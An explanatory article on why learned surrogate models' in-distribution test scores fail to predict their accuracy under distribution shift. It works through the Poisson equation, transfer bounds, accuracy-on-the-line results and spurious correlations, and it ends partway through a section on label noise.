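# Why a learned surrogate's in-distribution accuracy does not predict its performance outside the training distribution, and how evaluations can show the gap

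## What is a learned surrogate, and what does its test score measure?

A learned surrogate is a model that imitates a slower or more expensive process and is used in its place. The process it imitates, called the reference process, may be a fluid solver, a quantum-chemistry calculation, a robot simulator or a body of measurements. To build a surrogate, someone runs the reference process a limited number of times, records the inputs and outputs, and fits a model to them. Engineers have done this for decades with polynomials and Gaussian processes (a statistical method for interpolating between known points), and they also call such models emulators or metamodels. Most new surrogates are neural networks.

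Surrogates are attractive because they are fast. A car designer who wants less drag may consider hundreds of body shapes, and has to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern moving fluids, for the flow around each one. According to *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026), one such simulation can take hours, while a surrogate returns the flow around a given shape in milliseconds to seconds.

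In chemistry and materials science, the reference process is usually density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The paper *BLIPs* (2025) points out that the computation for a learned surrogate grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Chemists can therefore simulate more atoms over longer periods.

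Learned surrogates have gone furthest in daily use in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned model called the AIFS into operation beside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and updated it to a second version on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). By ECMWF's figures, a sister system that issues 51 slightly different forecasts runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that such models learn to step from one "analysis" to the next. An analysis is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, and forecasters get it by combining observations with a physical model, so the reference process here is partly measurement.

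Robot simulators are the fourth example. In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to replace the parts of a simulator that compute motion and contact. A faster successor, *FlashNeRD* (2026), trained a walking controller for the four-legged ANYmal robot in 34 seconds, 3.8 times faster than with the conventional simulator.

### Model families

Several overlapping families of models serve as surrogates. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a regular grid, so each output depends mainly on nearby inputs. The U-Net, a common form, reduces the grid's resolution and then restores it. Neural operators aim to learn a map from one function to another, independent of any particular grid. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) describes the two best-known designs. The Fourier Neural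 Operator applies learned filters to the wave components of a field. DeepONet combines a "branch" network, which encodes the input function, with a "trunk" network, which encodes the point where the output is evaluated.

Physics-informed networks are trained with a penalty for outputs that violate the governing equations. Graph networks pass messages between neighbouring mesh points or atoms, which suits irregular meshes. Transformers use learned weights to combine information from all parts of the input. Interatomic potentials are grouped by their task rather than their network architecture. They map the positions and types of atoms to an energy, and usually obtain the forces from the slope of that energy.

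### What a random test set measures

Whatever the model family, the builder divides the recorded cases into three sets. An optimiser fits the model's parameters to the training set. The builder uses the validation set to make choices during development, such as which version of the model to keep, and uses the test set only at the end, to compute the reported score.

Most builders divide the cases at random. *AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 3,815 simulated flows. It randomly assigns the 2,816 flows whose time averages had settled to training (2,011), validation (290) and testing (515). A random split catches memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training cases would do badly on the test cases. But all three sets come from one source regime, the conditions that supplied the data.

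Let p(x) be how often the source regime produces input x, and let e(x) be the surrogate's error on x. The test score estimates the in-distribution error, which is the average of e(x) weighted by p(x). Where p(x) is zero, e(x) can be arbitrarily large without changing this average. A target regime, the different conditions in which someone wants to use the surrogate, has its own weights q(x), which may fall mostly where p(x) is zero. The out-of-distribution error is the average of e(x) weighted by q(x), and the transfer gap is that error minus the in-distribution error. A larger random test set from the source regime estimates the average under p more precisely, but it still does not measure the average under q.

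Even the average under p can be unreliable when few cases are independent. Wing, Bogojeski and colleagues (2026) had only 78 distinct molecules in their dataset for *Accurate and Transferable Intermolecular Potential Based on Machine-Learned Molecular Electron Density*. They wanted no molecule to appear in both the training and test sets, but found that purely random splits often grossly overstated or understated the real error, so they balanced the two sets by interaction energy. Time series have a similar problem because neighbouring frames of a simulation are nearly identical. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) counted only two independent long trajectories in each 20-second recording, no matter how many overlapping windows could be cut from it.

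### Error measures

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared difference between prediction and reference. Its square root, RMSE, has the same units as the predicted quantity.

R-squared compares the MSE with the variance of the true values: R² = 1 − MSE / variance. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean of the true values scores 0. The score has no lower limit.

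Relative L2 error is the size of the error field divided by the size of the true field, where the "size" of a field is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A model that predicts zero everywhere has a relative L2 error of 1.

A surrogate that steps through time can be tested with a rollout, in which its own predictions become its next inputs. The rollout error is how far the predictions differ from the reference over a stated number of steps. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, gave their models seven true frames, ran them for 100 steps and computed the RMSE over the whole run. Singh reports the error separately at 1, 8, 100 and 368 steps, which matters because a model can be excellent at one step and poor at a hundred.

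These numbers should be compared with the error of a no-skill baseline, a trivial forecast that a useful surrogate must beat. For the robot, Singh uses a forecast that holds the last state. Sharpe and colleagues use the undisturbed flow, as though the object were absent. Their baseline differs from the true velocity by 44.0% of the inlet speed on average, compared with about 8% for ISLA, their best model for velocity.

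All of these scores measure error against the reference process, which has its own error against reality. Sharpe and colleagues divide a surrogate's error against a real flow into four parts: the equations differ from reality, the solver's output differs from the exact solution of those equations, the surrogate differs from the solver's output on familiar problems, and it differs further on unfamiliar ones. A random test set measures only the third part. In their data the second part is small, since refining the solver's mesh by a factor of 1.5 changed the mean velocity by 1.4% of inlet speed. Chemists can't always assume that the error in their reference calculations is small. Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, warn that a model trained on consistent but wrong reference calculations will reproduce their errors and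 still validate well against data from the same set. They call a low test-set RMSE "necessary but rarely sufficient".

### How a target regime can differ

The mildest change is an input shift, in which the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same. Nguyen and Sandfeld changed only the starting pattern, keeping the equations, physical parameters, numerical scheme and resolution fixed. In one case, they trained on images crowded with overlapping loops, which model defects in crystals, and tested on images with a few separate loops.

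New geometry is often an input shift too, though how new a shape is depends on the training set. If the training set contains variants of one sedan, another variant of it is closer to interpolation. *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials* (2026) describes a much larger shift. The training structures started from repeating cells of at most ten atoms, while the test structures included vacancies, surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains.

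A new grid is harder to classify, because rerunning the solver on a finer grid also changes the reference answer, as the 1.4% above illustrates. This difficulty remains for neural operators, which *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, describes as generalising across discretisations.

A physics shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. The public car datasets that Nerrise and colleagues compare differ in solver, turbulence model, mesh and air speed as well as body shape, so two nearly identical cars can have different "true" pressures. In atomistic work, according to Behler and colleagues, different treatments of electron spin can give qualitatively different reference forces for the same atoms.

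Whether a change counts as an input shift or a physics shift depends on what the surrogate receives. Sharpe and colleagues placed one car in several enclosures at the same inlet speed. Adding a second inlet raised the coefficient of force along the main flow direction from 0.026 to 0.55. This is an input shift for a surrogate that receives the enclosure's boundaries, but a physics shift for one that receives only the car's shape. That surrogate gets the same input with or without the second inlet, so no amount of training can make it predict both coefficients correctly.

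The remaining kind of shift comes from the surrogate's own use. During a rollout, small errors carry the model into states that the reference process never visited. *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) points out that an interatomic potential can be accurate at every training point and still generate a meaningless simulation, because pointwise accuracy does not control which states the simulation produces. Design optimisation has a similar effect, since the search keeps proposing shapes outside the dataset. For this reason, *Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction* (2026) uses wing sections collected during an optimisation as its out-of-distribution test. In these cases q(x) depends on the surrogate, so nobody can draw the test set before the surrogate exists.

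### A straight line through a curve

A small example shows how far apart the two errors can be. Suppose the reference process is y = x², the source regime is the interval from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, and the surrogate is a straight line. The line with the smallest mean squared error (MSE) is x − 1/6. Its largest error is 1/6, at the two ends, and its MSE over the interval is 1/180. The variance of x² there is 4/45, so R² = 1 − (1/180)/(4/45) ≈ 0.94, a score many people would accept.

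Now use the same line between 2 and 3. At x = 3 it gives 2.83 and the truth is 9.

| Measure | Source regime, 0 to 1 | Target regime, 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0056 | 17.3 |
| R-squared | 0.94 | −7.3 |
| Relative L2 error | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The MSE has grown about 3,100-fold. The relative L2 error has grown less than fourfold, partly because it involves a square root and partly because the true values are larger between 2 and 3. R-squared has gone from near-perfect to far worse than predicting the mean. Even for a line and a parabola, then, how much worse the fit gets depends on the measure, so a transfer gap means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

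This is a pure input shift because the rule y = x² holds on both intervals. More data from between 0 and 1 would not help, since the line is already the best linear fit over that whole interval. Testing on a million held-out points from there would still give an error of about 1/180.

A straight line cannot bend to follow x², and a plot of its errors would show this, because its predictions are too low at both ends of the training interval and too high in the middle. A neural network is flexible enough to fit x² as closely as anyone wants, on either interval or on both. Yet networks with far better scores than 0.94 also fail in new regimes. This leaves two questions. Why do models that are flexible enough to represent the right answer still fail, and how can someone detect the failure before relying on a surrogate in the target regime?

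## Why can a near-perfect fit be wrong outside the training data?

A surrogate can learn a wrong answer even when it could match the reference process exactly. *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* (Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang, 2026) works out such a case for one of the simplest equations in physics.

The reference process solves the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −k u″ = f, on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends. The equation describes, for example, a string stretched between two pegs, where f(x) is the load at each point, u(x) is how far the string sags there, and k is its tension. The reference process takes a load and returns the sag.

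The equation is linear, so the sag under two loads together is the sum of the sags under each. We therefore only need to know the response to a load at any single point, called the Green's function. For the string, it is a tent with its peak under the load. If k = 1 and the load sits at s, the height of the tent is (1 − s)x to the left of s and (1 − x)s to the right. Any load is a sum of point loads, so any sag is a sum of tents. *Neural Green's Functions* (Yoo, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the Green's function depends only on the geometry of the domain, so whoever has it can solve the equation for every load.

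On a grid, the load and the sag become lists of numbers, f and u, and the Green's function becomes a matrix A with u = Af. Each column of A holds the tent for one grid point. The simplest surrogate replaces A with another matrix W, so that it predicts u = Wf. Gradient descent adjusts the entries of W to reduce the squared error on the training examples. This surrogate is flexible enough to be exact, since setting W = A would give zero error on every possible load.

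### Where gradient descent stops

Suppose all the training loads are cubic polynomials. Each one is a mixture of 1, x, x² and x³, so we can write it as f = Bc, where the four columns of B hold those functions at the grid points and c holds four random coefficients with mean zero. Most of the paper's experiments use a grid of 22 points. A load on that grid can vary in 22 independent directions, but the cubics vary in only four.

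Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those four directions. Multiplying a load by U Uᵀ keeps the part of it that a cubic could produce and removes the remainder. Multiplying by I − U Uᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, keeps only the remainder. If the surrogate starts as the matrix W₀, training converges to

W* = A U Uᵀ + W₀ (I − U Uᵀ).

On cubic loads, W* gives exactly the right answer. On the remainder of any other load, it gives whatever W₀ gave before training began.

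The proof starts with one step of gradient descent, which adds η(A − W)BBᵀ to W when averaged over the training loads. Here η is the step size. BBᵀ maps any load perpendicular to the training family to zero, so no step changes the surrogate's output for such a load. Within the family, each step multiplies the error in a given direction by 1 − ηd², where d is a singular value of B that measures how strongly the training loads vary in that direction. This error goes to zero if the step size is small enough. Adding the two results gives the formula.

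The result holds even with unlimited, noise-free data. A finer grid only adds directions that the cubics do not cover. Queiruga and colleagues trained matrices on polynomials of various degrees and found that the errors matched the theory almost to machine precision at low degrees but diverged from it at high degrees, where B becomes numerically unstable. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. The theorem doesn't strictly cover AdamW, so the agreement suggests that the result does not depend much on this detail.

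### Two numbers in, two numbers out

The smallest example has two grid points. Let A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself. Every training input is a multiple of (1, 1), and W₀ = 0. Then U is the single column (1, 1)/√2, every entry of U Uᵀ is 0.5, and every entry of the learned matrix A U Uᵀ is 1.5.

All four entries of W start at 0 and stay equal throughout training, so we can track them as a single value, w. If the coefficients of the training inputs have a mean square of 1, each step adds η(3 − 2w) to w. With η = 0.25, w goes from 0 to 0.75, 1.125, 1.3125 and on towards 1.5.

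| Input | True output | Learned output | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | 0.16 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.32 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

The error grows with the input's component along (1, −1). Training never repairs it because adding any multiple of the matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] to W leaves the output for (1, 1), and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient in that direction is zero, so gradient descent never moves W along it. Training for longer or on more multiples of (1, 1) would not change this, but a single example at (1, 0) would make the loss vary in that direction.

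The answer of zero depends on where training started. If training had started from W₀ = [[5, −5], [−5, 5]], it would have ended at [[6.5, −3.5], [−3.5, 6.5]]. This matrix is also exact on (1, 1), but it maps (1, −1) to (10, −10), which is ten times too large. Both surrogates have zero error on any test set from the source regime.

Real training sets rarely omit a direction entirely, so suppose the inputs also vary along (1, −1), but only a hundredth as strongly. With a step size of 0.05 and W₀ = 0, the error along (1, 1) falls by 10% per step and is negligible after 100 steps. The error along (1, −1) falls by 0.001% per step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve. After 100 steps, the relative L2 error is about 0.3% on held-out inputs from the source regime but still about 100% on (1, −1). Longer training would eventually reduce the error on (1, −1), but with such a low test error, the builder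 would have almost no reason to continue.

### Richer data can make a fit worse

If the builder already knows the form of the equation, the surrogate may need to learn only the tension k. On a grid, the builder usually replaces u″ with a finite-difference formula, or "stencil". The three-point stencil takes the value on the left, minus twice the value in the middle, plus the value on the right, and divides by Δx², where Δx is the grid spacing. The builder then finds the number w for which −w times this formula best matches the load. With the right equation and only one unknown, one would expect errors only from too little data.

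The second theorem of Queiruga and colleagues contradicts this. The error of a stencil of order q shrinks in proportion to Δx^q (q = 2 for three points). Let p be the degree of the polynomial training loads. If p is less than q, the fit returns w = k exactly. If p is q or more, the relative error |w − k|/|k| is approximately μ_q Δx^q, where μ_q is a constant that depends on the stencil, and each further degree adds another term.

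For example, a string with the shape u = x − x⁴ has −u″ = 12x². The three-point stencil gives 12x² + 2Δx² instead, so the fitted w falls below k. The best fit over the interval is w = 0.997k with Δx = 0.1 and 0.9993k with Δx = 0.05. Adding more examples of the same shape, even noise-free ones, changes neither value. The bias is small, and it arises only because the load is quadratic. A constant or linear load would have given k exactly.

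The same mechanism appeared in a physics-informed network that estimated k while fitting u. Its error in k grew with the degree of the training polynomials. Higher-degree polynomials had the opposite effect on the matrix surrogate, lowering its error on sine and cosine loads because they cover more directions. Whether more varied training data help therefore depends on what the builder has already fixed in the model.

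### Training on one family and testing on the others

The theorems cover a matrix and a one-parameter fit. To test whether other surrogates behave similarly, Queiruga and colleagues built 25 datasets of 10,000 examples each. One contained piecewise-linear loads, which consist of straight segments joined at the grid points. The other 24 contained polynomials, sines or cosines, with eight levels of complexity for each. The researchers trained each type of model from scratch on every dataset and tested it on all 25, producing a 25-by-25 grid of errors for each type.

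The error changed abruptly across these grids. The mean squared error in an unfamiliar family could be more than 10⁸ times the training error, and at the sharpest boundaries the error jumped by a factor of about 10¹⁰. These ratios are large partly because the best models reached a training error of about 10⁻²⁰ on clean data. Adding random noise to the training data raised the best error to about 10⁻⁹, but the boundaries stayed where they were.

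The types differed in how well they generalized within a family, for instance from a mixture of five sine waves to a mixture of three of them.

| Surrogate | Error on its own training family | Carries over to simpler loads of the same kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | Very low | Yes |
| Deep linear (two matrices in sequence) | Low | For sines and cosines, but not polynomials |
| Multilayer perceptron | Low | No |
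| DeepONet | Low | Mostly, with somewhat higher error |
| Fourier Neural Operator | Low on some families only | Roughly as DeepONet |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | About 10⁻⁶ at best | Yes, but less clearly |

The most striking row is for the multilayer perceptron, a plain network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It can fit cubics well and still fail on quadratics, even though a quadratic is a cubic whose leading coefficient is zero. A likely reason is that its design does not force its response to a sum of loads to equal the sum of its responses to the individual loads.

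The physics-informed DeepONet's failure is more surprising, because its training penalises violations of the Poisson equation. But the penalty is summed only over the loads in the training set, so violations under other loads are not penalised.

Piecewise-linear data were the exception. On a grid, such loads can take any value at any point, so they cover every direction. U Uᵀ is then the identity matrix, and the formula gives W* = A. The matrix trained on this dataset had low error on all the families, and the deep linear model and the perceptron partly generalized. For the finite-difference fit, this dataset gave the highest errors by orders of magnitude, because the stencil relies on a smoothness that these functions lack.

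### Pressing on one point at a time

The Green's function can also be used to inspect what a trained surrogate has learned. Queiruga and colleagues feed the surrogate a load of 1 at one grid point and 0 everywhere else. If it has learned the operator, the output is the tent for that point. Repeating this for every point gives a complete matrix to compare with A.

In the two-point example, the learned matrix maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), whereas the true columns are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Since the learned columns are identical, the matrix has no inverse. A problem with the inverse is a useful warning sign on larger grids too. A matrix trained on cubics looks roughly like the true A, but its inverse is nothing like the true inverse, which is a stencil with non-zero entries only on and beside the diagonal. Only the piecewise-linear dataset gave a matrix that could be inverted reliably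 to recover that stencil.

The probe also works on networks. After training on cubics, the networks had low training error but showed no recognisable tents. The perceptron and the DeepONet showed them after training on piecewise-linear data, while the Fourier Neural Operator produced something similar only after one of the cosine runs. The probe is weaker evidence for a network than for a matrix, because a nonlinear model can respond correctly to each point load alone and still respond wrongly to a combination of them.

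One remedy is to build the linear structure into the surrogate. The network of Yoo and colleagues takes only the shape of the domain as input and predicts a matrix that stands in for the Green's function. This matrix is then multiplied by the load to give the solution. On heat conduction in mechanical parts, this reduced the error by 13.9% on average compared with Transolver, the transformer surrogate on which they based their network. The choice of training loads still matters, because the training loss compares solutions under those loads. The model u = Wf was also linear, and it could still be wrong outside the training data. The matrix that Yoo and colleagues' network predicts is also symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but in the two-point example infinitely many matrices with both properties fit the training data perfectly.

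The theory and experiments from Queiruga and colleagues cover only linear equations. Besides the string, they tested the matrix surrogate on the two-dimensional Poisson equation and on the biharmonic equation, which has a fourth derivative in place of the second, and found the same pattern. The results give no error estimate for turbulent flow or for atoms, but they show that complicated physics is not the only reason surrogates fail in new regimes.

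### Two factors in every error

A related calculation shows how the surrogate and its inputs share responsibility for an error. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, studied the Poisson equation on a two-dimensional periodic grid. The equation treats each wave component of the load separately. It multiplies the component by 1/λ, where λ is larger for shorter waves. Their surrogate multiplies it by a learned number h(λ) instead. If fᵢ is the strength of component i in the load, the squared error in the slope of the solution is exactly

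sum over i of λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² |fᵢ|².

|fᵢ|² depends only on the load, and the factor in front of it depends only on the surrogate. A test score from the source regime measures that factor at the indices i where the training loads are strong, but gives almost no information about it at other indices.

Dong and Cheng trained a surrogate on waves up to frequency 12. When the test loads came from the same band, a prediction based on the surrogate's fit within the band had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual error. When they added waves up to frequency 28 to the test loads, the correlation fell to 0.31, even though the fit within the band had barely changed. The strength of the new waves alone had a correlation of 0.94 with the error.

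A shift can also reduce the error. When the authors kept all the test loads within the band but concentrated them at low frequencies, the error per unit of load fell from 0.177 to 0.069, because this surrogate happened to fit those frequencies best. The exact split holds only because their surrogate keeps the components separate, and most neural networks mix them.

### What general bounds promise

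Learning theory has a more general version of this split. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. Leaving out an allowance for finite samples, their bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

Any two models in the class from which the builder chooses disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The quantity ½d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models in the class. The last term, λ (unrelated to the waves above), is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in the class can reach. If λ is large, no model in the class is good in both regimes, and training on source data cannot be expected to find one that does well in the target regime.

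The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model, h*. On the target, the trained model's error is at most its rate of disagreement with h* plus the error of h*. The rate of disagreement on the target is at most the rate on the source plus ½d. The rate on the source is at most the sum of the two models' errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The two-point example closely fits this scheme if we extend the argument from predicting classes to predicting numbers. A is perfect in both regimes, so λ = 0, and the learned matrix has zero source error. The failure comes entirely from the middle term, because the model class contains matrices that give the same output on every multiple of (1, 1) but arbitrarily different outputs on (1, −1). The choice of model class and regimes fixes both the middle term and λ, so better training can lower only the source error.

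For models that predict numbers or fields, Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, give a similar bound:

target error ≤ source error + (L₁ + L₂) × W₁.

Here L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the true process and the surrogate. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in input. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source inputs would have to move to match the target inputs.

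The line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 has a mean absolute error of 0.064 in that source regime. Using it between 2 and 3 means moving each input by 2. The steepest slope of x² up to x = 3 is 6 and the slope of the line is 1, so the bound is 0.064 + (6 + 1) × 2, or about 14.06. The actual error is 4.0. Reducing the source error to zero would lower the bound by less than half a percent. A builder can change the distance instead, and Guerra and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of training inputs as the problem to solve.

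This form of the bound assumes a pure input shift. Nerrise and colleagues, whose car datasets come from different solvers, added a term for a physics shift. Their bound limits the difference between a fixed surrogate's target error and its source error, averaged over source shapes that they may weight towards the target:

|target error − source error| ≤ L × (distance between the two sets of shapes) + δ.

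The first term measures coverage. It is small when every target shape has a similar shape among the weighted source cases, provided that the surrogate's target error changes with shape at a rate of at most L. The second term, δ, is the largest difference between the surrogate's expected errors on the same shape in the two regimes. The proof of the bound uses an intermediate case, in which the source shapes are scored against the target's physics. This case differs from the target error only in the shapes and from the source error only in the physics.

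If the two sets of shapes are identical, the coverage term is zero, but δ remains. In the two-point example, suppose the target process is [[3, 1], [1, 3]] instead of [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The correct output for (1, 1) is now (4, 4), but the surrogate still returns (3, 3), a relative error of 25% on an input it had fitted perfectly. Testing the surrogate against the old process could not have revealed this error. The paper uses δ to explain why similar shapes did not guarantee successful transfer in its vehicle experiments.

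These bounds are all upper limits, so the error can be small even when the bound is large. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, argue that bounds which add a distance to the source error are often far too pessimistic. They trained a plain network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and a Fourier Neural Operator on the Navier-Stokes equations. In both cases, the error on distant test inputs kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs. An additive bound cannot explain this, because its distance term does not shrink as data is added.

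Their alternative multiplies the source error instead of adding to it, which is possible when the true process is extremely smooth. For example, suppose that the surrogate and the truth are both polynomials of degree 10 or less, and that they differ by at most one millionth everywhere between −1 and 1. A classical result then limits their difference to 0.0076 at 1.5, but only to 22.6 at 3, which is too large to be useful. So a small source error does ensure a small error within some zone around the training data, and the width of that zone depends on how smooth the process is. Adcock and colleagues prove results of this kind for functions and operators with very many inputs, and find that the zone can extend further along inputs that have less influence on the output.

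However, their training inputs vary in every direction, filling a box from −1 to 1 along each axis. The cubic loads on the string vary in only four of 22 directions, no matter how many loads the builder collects. The string's response is linear and therefore perfectly smooth, but that smoothness does not help in the other 18 directions, because the data contain no variation there to extrapolate from.

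## When does in-distribution accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

The bounds in the previous section limit how much worse a surrogate can get in a new regime. In practice, a builder who has trained ten surrogates needs to know whether the one with the best test score will also be the best in the target regime. The strongest evidence that it will comes from image recognition.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. The models also differed in size, random seed, optimiser, training time and amount of training data. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from its source dataset and on images from a second, shifted dataset, then plotted one accuracy against the other, with one point per model.

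Both axes used a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the region near 100%, where raw accuracies bunch together. On these axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

| Source images | Shifted images | R² of the line | Models |
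|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | A newly collected copy of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | A newly collected copy of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects, for estimating pose | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
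| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, or increasing its share of the training data from 1% to 80%, moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. Gains in source accuracy from these changes therefore came with predictable gains in target accuracy.

### Why the points can form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. In it, the inputs belong to two classes, centred at μ and −μ, and scatter around those centres with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier chooses the class by the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1. Its accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/σ.

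In the target regime, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the scatter becomes γσ. The probit accuracy is now

(α/γ)(θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ).

The first term is the old probit accuracy times a slope, α/γ, that is the same for every classifier. The second term is small when d is large, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. When d = 10,000, θ·Δ is typically about 0.01, so all the classifiers lie close to one line.

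The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned and that the scatter keeps its shape. The second assumption is testable. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes the shape of the scatter. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same covariance as the images.

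### A good ranking can hide a large gap

Even a perfect line need not be the line on which source and target accuracy are equal. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero, the model above gives these results:

| Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.8-fold |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5-fold |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2-fold |

The models keep the same ranking, but the best model's error rate in the target regime is five times its test error rate. A low intercept has a similar effect, since on a line with slope 1 and intercept −1, a source accuracy of 95% corresponds to a target accuracy of 74%.

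A high correlation therefore helps a builder choose a model but isn't enough to predict how accurate that model will be in the target regime. That prediction also requires the slope and intercept of the line relating the two accuracies. Fitting the line takes correct answers from the target regime to score at least a few models, although some researchers instead estimate it from how often models agree with one another.

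A model's "effective robustness" is its height above the line fitted to ordinary models. If the line predicts 87.5% out-of-distribution accuracy and a model reaches 90%, its effective robustness is 2.5 percentage points. The measure separates models that transfer unusually well from models that are simply better everywhere. For example, Miller and colleagues applied models trained on ImageNet to the CIFAR-10 classes without further training. These models lay above the CIFAR-10 line, while ImageNet models that were also trained on CIFAR-10 lay on it.

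### Averages that conceal a reversal

Many researchers took these lines as a sign that shortcuts are rare in practice. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the right answer in the source regime but not in the target regime. For instance, an animal classifier might rely on daylight if most of its training photos of bobcats were taken by day. If models commonly relied on such features, those that exploited them best should have high source accuracy and low target accuracy.

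*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) undermines that inference. The researchers searched standard target datasets for subsets on which the relation reverses. One test used 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays as showing a medical finding or not. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. Accuracy on the remaining images rose steeply enough with source accuracy to hide the reversal in the average.

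The researchers chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others, because a search through enough subsets could always turn up a negative correlation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The subsets that reversed the correlation varied greatly in size. In a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the correlation reversed on only about 6% of the target images.

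Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the problem to the choice of target data. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the correlation, which suggests that the shifts in those datasets do not test for this reliance. The correlations that Miller and colleagues measured therefore still hold, but only as averages over particular target datasets.

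A model can learn to rely on a spurious feature even when the task is easy to learn without it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves that this can happen with linear classifiers trained by gradient descent.

### Noisy labels and the wrong line

Random errors in the training labels can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy across a whole target dataset. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, flipped some labels at random, and trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The target images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Source and target accuracy rose together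 when few labels were flipped, but when many were flipped, the networks that scored higher on the source scored lower on the target.

They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, linking the label to the geographic region and adding label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was negative. Without noise the relation was positive, so the shortcut alone did not reverse it. The relation was also positive, though weaker, among networks that were too small, too strongly regularised or stopped too early to fit all the noisy labels.

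To memorise a wrong label, a model has to distinguish that example from its correctly labelled neighbours. It does this using "nuisance" features, which have no bearing on the right answer, and ends up with many small weights on them.

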